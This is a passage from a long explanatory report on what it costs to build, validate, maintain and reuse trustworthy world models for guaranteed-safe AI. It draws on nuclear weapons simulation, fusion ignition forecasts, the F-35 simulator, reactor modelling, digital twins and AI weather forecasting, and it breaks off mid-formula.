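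The list of things to check also has to be complete. Cell surfaces carry sugars and fats as well as proteins, and the mix varies between tissues and people. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 relevant surface proteins, there are 30,000 pairs to check. Some effects may also depend on several molecules acting together. Checking each viral protein against every combination of two surface proteins would add about 45 million cases, and nobody can rule these out just because they are inconvenient to compute.

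Checking so many pairs makes false alarms a serious problem. If the model wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000, a harmless virus with 30,000 pairs will produce about 30 false alarms, and almost every harmless sequence will fail. To pass 99% of harmless sequences, the model could wrongly flag only about one pair in 3 million, if the errors are independent. Making the check less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing a real danger. A useful guarantee therefore needs a very accurate model of how proteins interact, even though the model can err on the safe side.

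Validation is also difficult. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous examples requires testing it on about 3,000 independent ones, and it has to catch them all. Many known viruses are closely related, so they are not independent examples, and scientists can't responsibly create thousands of new dangerous viruses to test a model. Known viruses may also be a poor guide to what an attacker would design with AI, since the attacker would look for something the model misses.

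Ammann concedes that the plan is "too hard for current capabilities in various ways". She goes beyond a yes-or-no check and imagines combining it with stored antibody designs and a wide monitoring network, so that other defences would remain if it missed a threat. The overall system could then tolerate more errors in the model. It would also be a large public-health programme, and she gives no cost for it.

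She also writes that guaranteed-safe AI best suits fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. By that standard, cell entry looks like a poor early application. Researchers were surprised by a substitute enzyme in one of the simplest bacteria known, and they still don't know what a fifth of the protein-coding genes do in a cell designed to be simple.

Ordinary software could provide a much narrower guarantee. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that matches a fixed list of known pathogens under a stated rule, and engineers could prove that its program applies the rule correctly. The world model would need hardly any biology. The proof wouldn't cover pathogens missing from the list, so its value would depend on how well experts maintained the list and chose the rule.

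| Item | Biological models |
| --- | --- |
| What the model covers | The life cycle of a very simple bacterium, part of *E. coli*, gene activity, or a single quantity such as blood glucose |
| Money and staff time | No public total for the *M. genitalium* model. $30 million for the Illinois centre, which does much else; 15,000 GPU-hours for 50 simulated cells. |
| Measurements needed | Thousands of reaction rates and concentrations, many of them borrowed from other species; for insulin, each patient's sensitivity and frequent glucose readings |
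| Demonstrated error | 79% accuracy on which genes *M. genitalium* needs, and consistent growth rates for two-thirds of 12 strains. The minimal cell's average cycle was within two minutes of the real one, after experiments had guided the model. |
| Upkeep | New reactions and corrected rates as biologists discover them; regular measurements for models of patients and bioreactors. No separate cost figures for whole-cell models. |
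| Decisions the model is trusted to make | Which experiments to run next, for whole-cell models; early tests of insulin-pump software, for diabetes simulators. No model can yet certify that an arbitrary genetic sequence is harmless. |

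## What did the largest government simulation programmes spend to earn trust?

Scientists can't responsibly create thousands of dangerous viruses to validate a model. US weapons laboratories have a similar problem, because the country stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. The government has since spent billions of dollars simulating nuclear weapons, and it now spends about twice as much on related experiments as on simulation. It has also paid for large simulators of laser fusion, air combat and nuclear reactors. These programmes probably come closest to showing what people will pay for a trustworthy model when they can't simply test the real system.

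### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

Weapon designers used computers from the early 1950s, but their calculations could be fairly crude because an underground explosion would show whether they were right. Designers often needed several explosions to cover all the conditions a weapon might meet, according to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023). In the mid-1990s, the department set up a computing initiative, now called the Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme, to help replace those tests. Few people accepted at first that simulation and smaller experiments could replace full tests.

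The programme first aimed to build a computer that could perform 100 trillion operations per second, and it did so in 2005. Its current flagship, El Capitan, is more than ten thousand times faster and cost $620 million.

Early plans put the cost of the initiative from 1996 to 2004 at about $5.2 billion. The programme's regular budget was $850 million in 2025 and $866 million in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Congress added $115 million for AI. The department has requested $910 million for 2027 and expects to need more than $1 billion a year by 2030. A cumulative total is harder to find, but if spending averaged between $600 million and $866 million a year from 2005 to 2026, the programme has cost roughly $18 billion to $24 billion, without adjusting for inflation.

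The programme also depended on retiring weapons scientists it couldn't replace later. In Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998), an official named Weigand said only these scientists understood the systems well enough to validate the new simulation tools. The department is still digitising old paper and film records of weapons research.

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped, and modellers can check a new code against the records. ASC's budget doesn't include the cost of those tests, so an estimate based on it for a world model in a new field would leave out the cost of validation data.

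### Comparing margins with uncertainties

In 2001, the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. As GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* explains, they list the factors most critical to a weapon's operation. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.) For each factor, they estimate the margin *M*, which is its distance from the point of failure, and the uncertainty *U* in that estimate. They then look at the ratio

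*M* / *U*.

The heated tank's predicted temperature was 6 degrees below the limit. The ratio of that margin to the engineers' error bound of 5 degrees is 1.2, so the tank looks safe. With the true bound of 8 degrees, the ratio is only 0.75.

The verifier's proof for the tank succeeds exactly when *M*/*U* is greater than 1. So the weapons laboratories' method and a guaranteed-safe proof can use the same arithmetic, and they differ mainly in how well people can justify *U*.

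The meaning of the ratio also depends on how *U* is defined. If the error never exceeds *U*, a ratio above 1 rules out failure. If *U* is one standard deviation of a bell curve, a ratio of 1 leaves a 16% chance of failure, and a ratio of 2 leaves about 2.3%. Even 2.3% may be too high for a system with many critical factors. If ten independent factors each have a ratio of 2, the chance that at least one fails is about 21%.

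The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying* (2009) examined how the laboratories applied the method. Its committee found that the laboratories defined some terms differently, which caused confusion, and it had seen no organised attempt to compare their ways of quantifying uncertainty. A ratio of 2 from one laboratory might therefore not mean the same as a ratio of 2 from another.

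The committee supported wider use of the method but found that it relies on expert judgment and that the laboratories had not identified all the critical factors and their margins. A system can therefore fail because of a factor missing from the list, even if every ratio on the list is comfortable. The National Academies wanted more work on how to identify and combine uncertainties.

According to the National Academies, the ratio is most effective for tracking changes over time. Suppose added insulation raises the tank's predicted temperature by one degree, and the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.0. If the engineers have misjudged *U* by the same amount in both years, the fall is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show how close the tank is to its limit.

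Eardley (2005), in a study for the government's JASON science advisers, explains that this work is needed because the moratorium on nuclear testing rules out direct experimental verification. The laboratories use the ratios in an annual assessment of whether the country needs to resume testing. They combine simulations with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, data from old tests and expert judgment, according to the National Academies. So far they have concluded that no test is necessary, though nobody can check that conclusion directly without one.

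This evidence is strongest for weapons similar to those the laboratories tested. The department's history of ASC describes a move towards fundamentally modified or new weapons, for which the old data will be less directly relevant.

### Two forecasts of fusion ignition

Laser fusion is a better test of simulation because scientists can do the experiment. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore uses lasers to compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen isotopes, partly to study the conditions inside nuclear weapons. Ignition means fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

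From 2009 to 2012, NIF's scientists ran a campaign to reach ignition. Their simulations had predicted that the main design would release more than 10 megajoules, but the best shots released a few thousand joules, less than a thousandth of that.

By the ratio, ignition required a little under 2 megajoules, and the simulations predicted over 8 megajoules more than that. Their error was larger than this margin. Such errors are likely because fusion heats the fuel further once it is hot enough, but very little happens if the fuel falls slightly short of that temperature. An uneven implosion, or capsule material mixing into the fuel, can keep it below that temperature.

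A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain an error this large. Livermore was one of ASC's three laboratories, and by 2007 the programme had a 500-teraFLOPS machine, five times as fast as its original target. The scientists needed experiments to find out which parts of the simulation were wrong.

Livermore achieved ignition on 5 December 2022. The capsule released 3.15 megajoules after the laser had delivered 2.1, according to Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*. A week earlier, a team there had estimated the probability of ignition at around 50%, much higher than for any previous design.

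*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the forecasting method. *Deep learning model successfully predicted ignition in inertial confinement fusion experiment* (Ham, 2025) gives the predicted probability of ignition as more than 70%. The two figures may come from different versions of the analysis.

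Spears's earlier talk, *Deep learning for physics*, describes the general approach. The researchers train a neural network on the output of simulations, with constraints that push its predictions to obey physical principles. They then adjust it with data from real experiments, which also lets them estimate how uncertain its predictions are. In *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023), Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues credited "data-informed uncertainty" for the high probability they had given to ignition.

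This was a forecast of something that had never happened, so it is better evidence than a model refitted to a past event such as the 1996 grid outage. But one success is weak evidence that the probability was right. It favours a forecast of 70% over one of 50% by only 1.4 to 1, and it would take a few dozen comparable shots to tell them apart reliably. The forecast also allowed a substantial chance of failure, which is acceptable when deciding whether to fire a laser but far too high for a safety guarantee.

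NIF's next upgrade will test the models outside their existing data. The department plans to raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules and expects this 18% increase to multiply the fusion yield by 5 to 10. Its budget tables show about $480 million for the project between 2026 and 2031. *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a Los Alamos-led team has also achieved ignition at NIF.

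### The F-35's late simulator

The F-35 fighter has to survive dense air defences and many enemy aircraft at once. The Pentagon can't assemble such a force for a test flight, so pilots fly these missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, which combines a simulated F-35 with simulated threats.

Around 2008, the F-35 programme planned to verify about 83% of the aircraft's capabilities through simulation laboratories, a flying test bed and desk studies. In 2010, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* warned that the network of laboratories and models was "largely unproven and unaccredited". Accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a particular use. Testers needed evidence that the combat simulator's aircraft and threats behaved enough like the real ones to support a judgment about how the F-35 would perform in war.

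As with other simulators, validation was weakest for conditions that nobody could test. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that in August 2020 the programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent even the F-35's own capabilities.

This delayed the decision to begin full-rate production, which the Pentagon normally makes after a weapon has shown acceptable performance and reliability. In 2019, officials still expected to make the decision that December. The Pentagon blamed a delay of more than a year on difficulties connecting the F-35 to the simulator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By April 2022, the decision was more than ten years behind the original plan, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributed this largely to the simulator. The 2019 target was already about seven years behind that plan, so other development problems must also have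 contributed.

The test pilots finished the simulator trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The simulator's total cost doesn't seem to be public.

Waiting for the simulator may have cost more. The Pentagon kept buying aircraft in the meantime, at a planned rate of up to 152 a year. GAO calculated that the Pentagon would own about one-third of its planned fleet before the production decision, and warned that it would have to repair more aircraft if testing revealed further problems. Airforce Technology's *F-35 reaches full scale production but more than 90% of engines are late* gives a planned fleet of 2,470, so a third is over 800 aircraft. If each needed $1 million of repairs, the repairs would cost over $800 million.

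The Pentagon waited for the simulator before formally approving full-rate production, but it bought hundreds of jets in the meantime. Similarly, if the world model for an AI system is years late and the system appears to work, its owner may use the system on a large scale and call it a trial.

### A reactor model that industry could use

The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL) cost much less than ASC. The Department of Energy was willing to spend $125 million on it over at least five years (Bumpus, 2020, *CASL wraps up 10 years of solving nuclear problems*), and CASL reported an award of $122 million. If the second five years cost about the same, the total was roughly $250 million, less than a third of what ASC now receives in one year.

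The consortium first concentrated on the core, vessel and internal parts of one common type of reactor, and left most other equipment and reactor types for its second five years, according to a project summary by CASL. Its software, VERA, can simulate a whole reactor down to a single fuel rod, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Virtual Environment for Reactor Applications*.

Plant owners also provided measurements from working reactors and expertise for validation, and engineers used VERA to study a fuel reload design at the Catawba plant, according to CASL (2017). They were looking at deposits on fuel rods that can distort how power is distributed through the core. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that the developers validated VERA against every fuel cycle of the Watts Bar 1 reactor.

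Normal operation doesn't provide data on accidents, though. The same journal describes a simulation of a broken steam line that identified the same worst case as the plant's existing safety analysis, but this shows only that two calculations agree. The article presents VERA as a layer of protection on top of conservative designs, so the plant's safety does not rest on VERA alone.

Better predictions can pay for themselves in ordinary operation. CASL estimated in a slide presentation that a 1% error in predicting a core's reactivity, which determines how long the fuel can sustain the reaction, costs a one-gigawatt plant $4 million a year. Removing such an error at 30 plants would save about as much in one year as the consortium's first award. Existing tools may already have had errors below 1%, which would make the saving smaller.

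The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, took the first commercial licence for VERA, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *VERA nuclear reactor simulation software licensed for commercial use*. CASL reports that engineers also applied VERA to the NuScale and AP1000 reactor designs, and that the consortium worked with the US nuclear regulator on new fuels. By the end of the programme, CASL (2020) described the software as widely deployed.

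### Computers, experiments or staff?

ASC's supercomputers account for a small part of what the government spends to be confident in its weapons. The table shows the 2026 budget for stockpile research, technology and engineering, excluding separate AI money and other one-off funds.

| Budget line | 2026 budget | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment Science, mainly experiments and their facilities | $976 million | 29% |
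| Advanced Simulation and Computing | $866 million | 26% |
| Inertial Confinement Fusion, including NIF | $829 million | 25% |
| Weapon technology and manufacturing | $254 million | 8% |
| Engineering, including ageing and radiation tests | $240 million | 7% |
| Rapid and advanced capabilities | $145 million | 4% |
| Total | $3.31 billion | 100% |

Assessment Science and fusion together cost about twice as much as simulation (ASC). Some of that money pays for modelling, and the experiments have other uses, so validation accounts for only part of it. Livermore's 2026 budget alone includes $518 million for fusion and $238 million for ASC (Department of Energy, 2026).

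The department's equipment list includes about $143 million for supercomputers in 2026, which is a sixth of ASC's budget and about 4% of the $3.31 billion total. Much of the rest of ASC's budget presumably pays for the staff who write the codes, model the physics, validate the results and run the machines.

This fits the earlier division of costs between work on a computer and measuring a real system. Cheaper computing would help these programmes less than a cheaper way to learn how real plutonium ages or a real capsule implodes. CASL could keep its budget low partly because reactor owners had already paid for plants that produce measurements every day.

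| Item | Large government simulation programmes |
| --- | --- |
| What the model covers | Nuclear weapons through their whole life; the implosion of a fusion capsule; an F-35 in combat; a reactor core, from the whole core to a single fuel rod |
| Money and staff time | $866 million in 2026 for ASC, and perhaps $18–24 billion since 1996; $122 million for CASL's first five years. No public total seems to exist for the F-35 simulator. |
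| Measurements needed | Old nuclear tests and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion; fusion shots; F-35 test flights and data on threats; records from working reactors |
| Demonstrated error | Fusion simulations overestimated the yield by a factor of more than 1,000 in 2009–2012. In 2022, a forecast of 50% or more preceded ignition. Nobody can directly measure the error for a full nuclear explosion without a test. |
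| Upkeep | New computers every few years, new experiments as weapons age, and simulator updates when the F-35's software changes. The Department of Energy budgets $28.6 million a year for advanced reactor modelling of all kinds. |
| Decisions the model is trusted to make | Support for annual judgments on whether to resume nuclear testing; choice of fusion experiments; evidence for full-rate F-35 production; fuel and core design, alongside existing safety analyses |

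## Can reuse recover the cost of building and maintaining a model?

Engineers have applied CASL's reactor software to several reactor designs, which spreads its cost across them. Guaranteed-safe AI could save money in the same way if many AI systems used one world model. The savings would depend on how much of the model each new user has to redo and on the cost of keeping it up to date.

### The case for reuse

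Developers have a reason to skip expensive safety measures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that thorough testing is expensive and that developers would presumably have to repeat it for each new AI system. They expect developers to be able to spread much of the cost of guaranteed-safe AI over time. Once people have good safety specifications and scalable verification methods, checking another AI system against the same specifications should be much cheaper.

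That argument leaves out the world model, which may well be the most expensive component. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers can reuse both the world model and the specification for new AI systems.

Suppose a grid operator replaces its AI controller every year for ten years. If it built a new £50 million world model each time, it would spend £500 million. A single model that lasted ten years would cost £50 million plus upkeep. Replacing the controller doesn't change the grid's lines and power stations, so a large saving is plausible.

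Reuse across different applications is less promising. ARIA (2025) described its programme as a general-purpose workflow for producing domain-specific AI agents, each checked against a world model of its own domain. Ammann also expects individual applications to be fairly narrow and the generality to come from the workflow. Modelling tools and proof methods could carry over from power grids to drug supply chains, but data about electrical transformers would not.

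### What has to stay the same

A new AI system can use an existing world model only if it acts in the same domain and can take the same actions as the old system. Two national grids obey the same physics but have different lines and control settings, so a model of one can't be used for the other without changes. If the old controller could only charge batteries and the new one can also reprogram inverters, engineers have to extend the model.

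The safety question has to be the same too. For example, a power-flow model that is good enough for checking overloads can't show whether generators will stay synchronized. A sound model may also limit a quantity in only one direction. To keep the heated tank from overheating, the engineer in the earlier example assumed that it loses *at least* 5% of its excess heat per step. Proving that the water stays hot enough to kill bacteria would require a limit on the *most* heat it can lose, which the model doesn't provide.

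Finally, the AI system must not push its surroundings outside the domain of validity, which may happen through people's reactions to it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the safety record no longer applies. The researchers advise developers to assume that such shifts will happen.

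Several AI systems that use the same model at once can also invalidate each other's guarantees. Suppose five companies run battery controllers on one grid. Each proof assumes that 500 megawatts of reserve power are available and lets its controller use up to 200. Any one controller is safe on its own, but together the five could use 1,000 megawatts. The model then has to include the other controllers, so adding users makes it more expensive.

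Ammann describes a design that would make it easier to replace an AI controller. Engineers pair the AI controller with a simpler backup, and the verifier checks only that, over the next couple of steps, the system stays in a state from which the backup can recover. If the system might leave those states, the backup takes over. Engineers could then install a new AI controller without proving that it behaves well in every situation. But the model must still be accurate about which states the backup can recover from.

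### A formula for the cost per use

Let *F* be the cost of building a model, *T* the number of years it lasts, *m* the share of the building cost that goes on upkeep each year, and *k* the number of uses that split the bill. The yearly cost per use is

(*F*/*T* + *mF*) / *k*.

A hypothetical model costs £50 million to build, lasts ten years, has five uses and needs annual upkeep equal to 15% of its build cost. Spread over ten years, the build cost is £5 million a year. Upkeep adds £7.5 million a year, so each use costs £2.5 million a year. The table varies the upkeep rate and the number of uses.

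| Yearly upkeep | 1 use | 5 uses | 20 uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | £7.5 million | £1.5 million | £0.38 million |
| 15% | £12.5 million | £2.5 million | £0.63 million |
| 30% | £20 million | £4 million | £1 million |

Upkeep costs more than building whenever *m* is greater than 1/*T*, which is 10% for a ten-year life. At 15%, ten years of upkeep cost £75 million. Because upkeep is the larger expense, doubling the model's life from ten to 20 years reduces the annual cost for each of five uses only from £2.5 million to £2 million.

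The formula also assumes that the users share the whole model. Often they can share only part of it. If the shared part costs *G* to build and each user has to spend another *S* on its own part, the yearly cost per use is

(1/*T* + *m*)(*G*/*k* + *S*).

Suppose £20 million of the £50 million pays for equations and software, and the other £30 million pays for measuring one particular grid. If five grids share the equations and software, each pays £8.5 million a year, 32% less than the £12.5 million it would pay alone. Sharing the whole model would save 80%. However many grids join, each still pays £7.5 million a year for its own measurements.

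Safety guarantees add more to the cost of measurement than to any other cost, so stronger guarantees are likely to increase *S* more than *G*. Reuse would then save a smaller share of the total cost.

Users of a shared model also share its mistakes. If the model leaves out an effect, every guarantee that depends on that effect may fail at the same time. But more users have more chances to notice the mistake, and the developers only have to correct it once.

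### Upkeep and drift

Nobody seems to have good figures for *m*. The National Academies found that the literature and documented practice focus on creating and deploying digital twins, with little on maintaining them. Many fields haven't clearly defined what maintaining a twin involves. The committee recommended that US federal agencies assess what they need to sustain the data, software, sensors and models in their main uses of twins. It also concluded that a virtual model is an asset that deserves continued investment, much as the physical system does.

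A common rule of thumb in software engineering is that maintaining a program costs more than developing it. For a program that lasts ten years, that means an *m* above 10%. A twin could well need more, because it becomes less accurate when the physical system changes, even if the software still runs correctly.

As another rough comparison, the US weapons simulation programme's regular budget for 2026 is about 17% of its planned cost from 1996 to 2004. Spending clearly continued after the original codes were running, but the true upkeep share is probably lower than 17%, because the figures ignore inflation and much of the current money pays for better models and new computers.

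For a safety guarantee, how quickly a model is updated matters as well as how much the updates cost. Suppose a region has 100 power plants and four of them change their control settings each year. US rules give owners 180 days to update a plant's model after a change. If every owner takes the full 180 days, the regional model is wrong about two plants on average. If the changes come at random times, all 100 plant models are up to date only about 14% of the time.

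That may be acceptable for planning, but a proof could rely on one of the outdated plant models. The operator could require owners to report changes before making them, or use bounds wide enough to cover any plausible plant setting.

### Weather models and models of a single asset

Weather forecasting is an unusually good case for sharing because each country needs measurements of recent weather in neighbouring countries to forecast its own. According to the National Academies, governments recognised the need to exchange this data in the mid-nineteenth century. National weather services now receive observations from ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites through a global network. One US archive publishes more than 700 terabytes of observations and analyses a month.

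Forecasters can also validate their models routinely, since they find out within days whether a forecast was right. A farmer who acts on a forecast doesn't change the rain, so more users don't push the atmosphere outside the conditions in which the model works.

A model made for one asset has few of these advantages. A factory can't use another factory's scan, and an engine maker has commercial reasons to keep its health models private. The National Academies found that biomedical researchers share models and data less widely than climate researchers, even allowing for privacy. In the formula, *G* is large and *S* is fairly small for a weather model, while the reverse may be true for a factory model.

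Supply chains probably fall in between. A team in Ammann's programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. Another drug company could presumably reuse much of that library, but it would have to add its own suppliers, stocks and delivery times. The programme has since cancelled its planned second phase for cyber-physical applications, so it may produce less evidence about reuse than ARIA hoped, though existing projects continue.

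With Destination Earth, the EU is trying to extend the shared approach from weather forecasts to a digital replica of the Earth system by 2030. The European Commission's *Destination Earth* (2022) gives the initial funding as €150 million until mid-2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026) allocates €120 million to it in the 2025–2027 work programme. These sums may not cover everything the EU has spent on it.

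The initiative has produced two twins, one for climate change and one for extreme weather. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, built them with more than 100 partner organisations. Both are now in operation, according to ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* (2026). They can, for example, replay a past heatwave as it might unfold in a world 2 degrees warmer. ESA's *Europe’s digital Earth gets ready to grow user community* (2026) reports that during the second phase, which began in 2024, the number of users grew from zero to more than 5,000 and the number of services from around 10 to more than 30.

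If the EU spends the €120 million evenly over three years, that comes to €8,000 a year for each of 5,000 users. But *k* would be less than 5,000, because someone who looks at a flood scenario once would never have paid for a climate model, so their visit doesn't save the cost of one. User numbers are also weak evidence of accuracy, and a safety case would need measured errors for its particular question.

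Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "climate agent" that would design geoengineering projects and verify that these stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Much of a climate twin's software and data would be useful for the agent's world model, but validating the twin for flood planning would not validate it for geoengineering. Unlike flood defences, geoengineering would deliberately change the climate, in ways nobody has tried. The agent would also need a model of the ecosystems it must not harm.

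### Joining separately built models

ECMWF plans to link its two twins more closely in the phase ending in June 2028, so users can follow an event from large-scale climate down to local extremes. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026) also aims for technical interoperability as new twins join. The National Academies expect digital twins in general to combine the best available simulators from different developers, which requires common interfaces.

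The Functional Mock-up Interface is a widely used open standard for packaging a simulation model so that other programs can run it. The package contains the model's code and a description of its inputs and outputs. When engineers join several packages, a coordinating program can advance each model by a short time, pass results between the models, and repeat.

The standard makes it much easier to connect models from different companies, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined simulation is correct. Suppose one model describes a tank with a heater and a cooler, and another describes a controller that changes the tank's temperature at a rate of half the current error per minute, where the error is the gap from the target temperature. A real controller would react continuously, and the error would shrink smoothly. But if the models exchange values only every five minutes, the simulated controller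 keeps using the old reading and changes the temperature by two and a half times the original error. A tank that starts 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too hot, then 9 too cold, then 13.5 too hot, even though each model is correct on its own and complies with the standard. If the models exchange values every minute instead, the simulated temperature settles.

Engineers would probably notice swings like these, but they could more easily miss a mismatch in the models' domains of validity. If someone has validated a solar farm model only for voltages within 10% of normal, and the grid model calculates a 15% dip, the coordinating program can pass that value to the solar farm model and continue the simulation. A developer can list minimum and maximum values in the package's description, but the standard doesn't require anyone to show that the model is accurate between them.

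A supplier can also deliver a package as compiled code, which keeps its equations secret. This encourages companies to share models, but it is a problem for guaranteed-safe AI. A verifier generally can't cover every case just by running the model many times, so it needs the equations or proven bounds on the outputs.

Formal contracts between components would provide some of what is missing. The solar farm's owner could guarantee that the farm stays connected as long as voltage stays within 10% of normal. The grid's engineers would then have to prove that voltage stays in that range as long as the farm stays connected. Each guarantee relies on the other, so the engineers also have to show that both hold at the start and that neither can fail first. Dalrymple and colleagues point to research on inferring such contracts automatically, but someone still has to test the farm to find out whether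 its contract is true.

Ammann plans a common modelling language with rules for combining models and a library of mathematical results about when combinations work. This could make it much cheaper to join models whose contracts are already sound. One open problem she lists is how a verified component can keep its assurance when another organisation uses it, since the new user needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to its own system. Her programme is still working out who will maintain its open-source tools after the programme ends in 2027.

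## Does AI make trustworthy models cheaper to build?

AI can already cut the energy needed to run some models by a factor of about a thousand, and it can write much of the code for others. It has done much less to lower the cost of measuring the real world, which is the largest expense in a safety guarantee. Weather forecasting shows both effects, because forecasters now run learned models alongside physics models every day.

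### How ECMWF trained a weather model in three days

ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours from now, given its state now and six hours ago. It doesn't solve any equations for the movement of air. The software feeds each prediction back in to get the next one, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

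*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that ECMWF first trained to predict single steps, using reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2022. ECMWF then trained it on chains of its own predictions, up to three days long, because errors build up when a model uses its own output as input. Training took about three days on a supercomputer. The set-up suggests 64 graphics processors (GPUs), so one training run would take about 4,600 GPU-hours and cost about $9,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The finished model produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one GPU.

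Research costs more than a single run. The experiments in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026), which compared several learned weather models, took more than 430,000 GPU-hours, or about $860,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is still cheap compared with the physics simulators that governments fund.

In July 2025, ECMWF added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that together show the range of weather to expect. According to ECMWF (2025), it runs over ten times faster than the physics-based system, uses about a thousandth of the energy and is up to 20% better on many measures. The comparison slightly favours the AI ensemble, because its grid points are 31 kilometres apart and those of the physics ensemble are 9. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also reports that the AI ensemble's forecasts are worse high in the atmosphere.

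### The archive behind the model

The three days of training depended on decades of earlier work. Most of the training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a "reanalysis") that ECMWF made by running a physics model and repeatedly correcting it with observations. It includes temperature estimates even for places that had no thermometer. ECMWF used about 0.75 million observations per day for 1979, rising to about 24 million per day by the end of 2018. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* calls ERA5 the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models.

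ERA5's successor, ERA6, gives some idea of the effort. It incorporates nearly a decade of research and development, according to Hersbach, Bell and colleagues in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*. ECMWF is producing it in ten-year blocks, several at a time, and each block takes slightly more than a year to compute. Hersbach and colleagues also cite an estimate that ERA5's value to society, as distinct from its production cost, is over €1 billion a year. ECMWF gives the data away, so developers of new weather models don't have to pay for it.

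AIFS also depends on the physics-based system every day, because that system combines the latest observations into the starting point for each forecast. ECMWF therefore has to keep running it and doesn't get the full energy saving.

Few other fields have anything like ERA5. A grid operator doesn't have 40 years of recordings of grids near collapse, and an engine maker has few detailed measurements from inside a running engine. Developers in those fields who wanted a model like AIFS would first have to pay to build a similar archive.

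### Forecasting record heat

A learned model could be cheap and accurate on ordinary days but fail in conditions absent from its training data. Researchers have tested this with record-breaking weather and disagree about the results.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. They compared several AI models with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics model. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES forecast the records better at almost every lead time. The AI models usually predicted too little heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

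*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) objects that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which is best done by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the best such forecast is 39, which would not break a 40-degree record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. A run of a physics model follows one possible future, so it sometimes predicts the record and sometimes gives a false alarm.

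Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They included two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for every 100 forecast, three days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 72 |
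| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |

Even a perfect forecast of the average would understate the extremes on record days, so the result from Zhang and colleagues doesn't show that learned models can't extrapolate.

The statistical correction is far simpler than a neural network, yet it cut the physics ensemble's missed records to about the level of the AI ensembles. It did so partly by predicting too many records, which is the usual drawback of a looser model.

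None of these ensembles is a sound overapproximation. Even if an ensemble's probabilities were perfect, the real temperature would be higher than all 50 members about one time in 51. Across 1,000 independent places, that would happen about 20 times a day.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examined more extreme weather, also for 2022. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on heat records. The advantage rose to 55–62% for heat that beat a place's old record for the calendar month by more than two standard deviations (calculated from that month's highest temperature there each year). But there were only 28 such cases, and most of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble. This doesn't settle which is better, because scoring only the days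 when a record fell favours a system that predicts too many records, as the physics ensemble did. For a safety guarantee, though, a missed extreme matters more than a false alarm. The results for wind were mixed.

The choice of reference data also changed the rankings. The researchers counted 5,129 heat records using ERA5 as the reference and 3,514 using ECMWF's operational analysis. Three of the four AI ensembles had better overall temperature scores than the physics ensemble against ERA5, but much worse scores against the operational analysis. Faster models don't help with this problem, because people first have to agree on what the temperature was. Wessel and colleagues did confirm their results against weather station data.

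### Negative rain and other repairs

Early versions of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. They also predicted more rain from convection, the rising of warm air, than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both by changing the network's last layer. It now sets negative rainfall to zero, and it calculates convective rain as

convective rain = *c* × total rain

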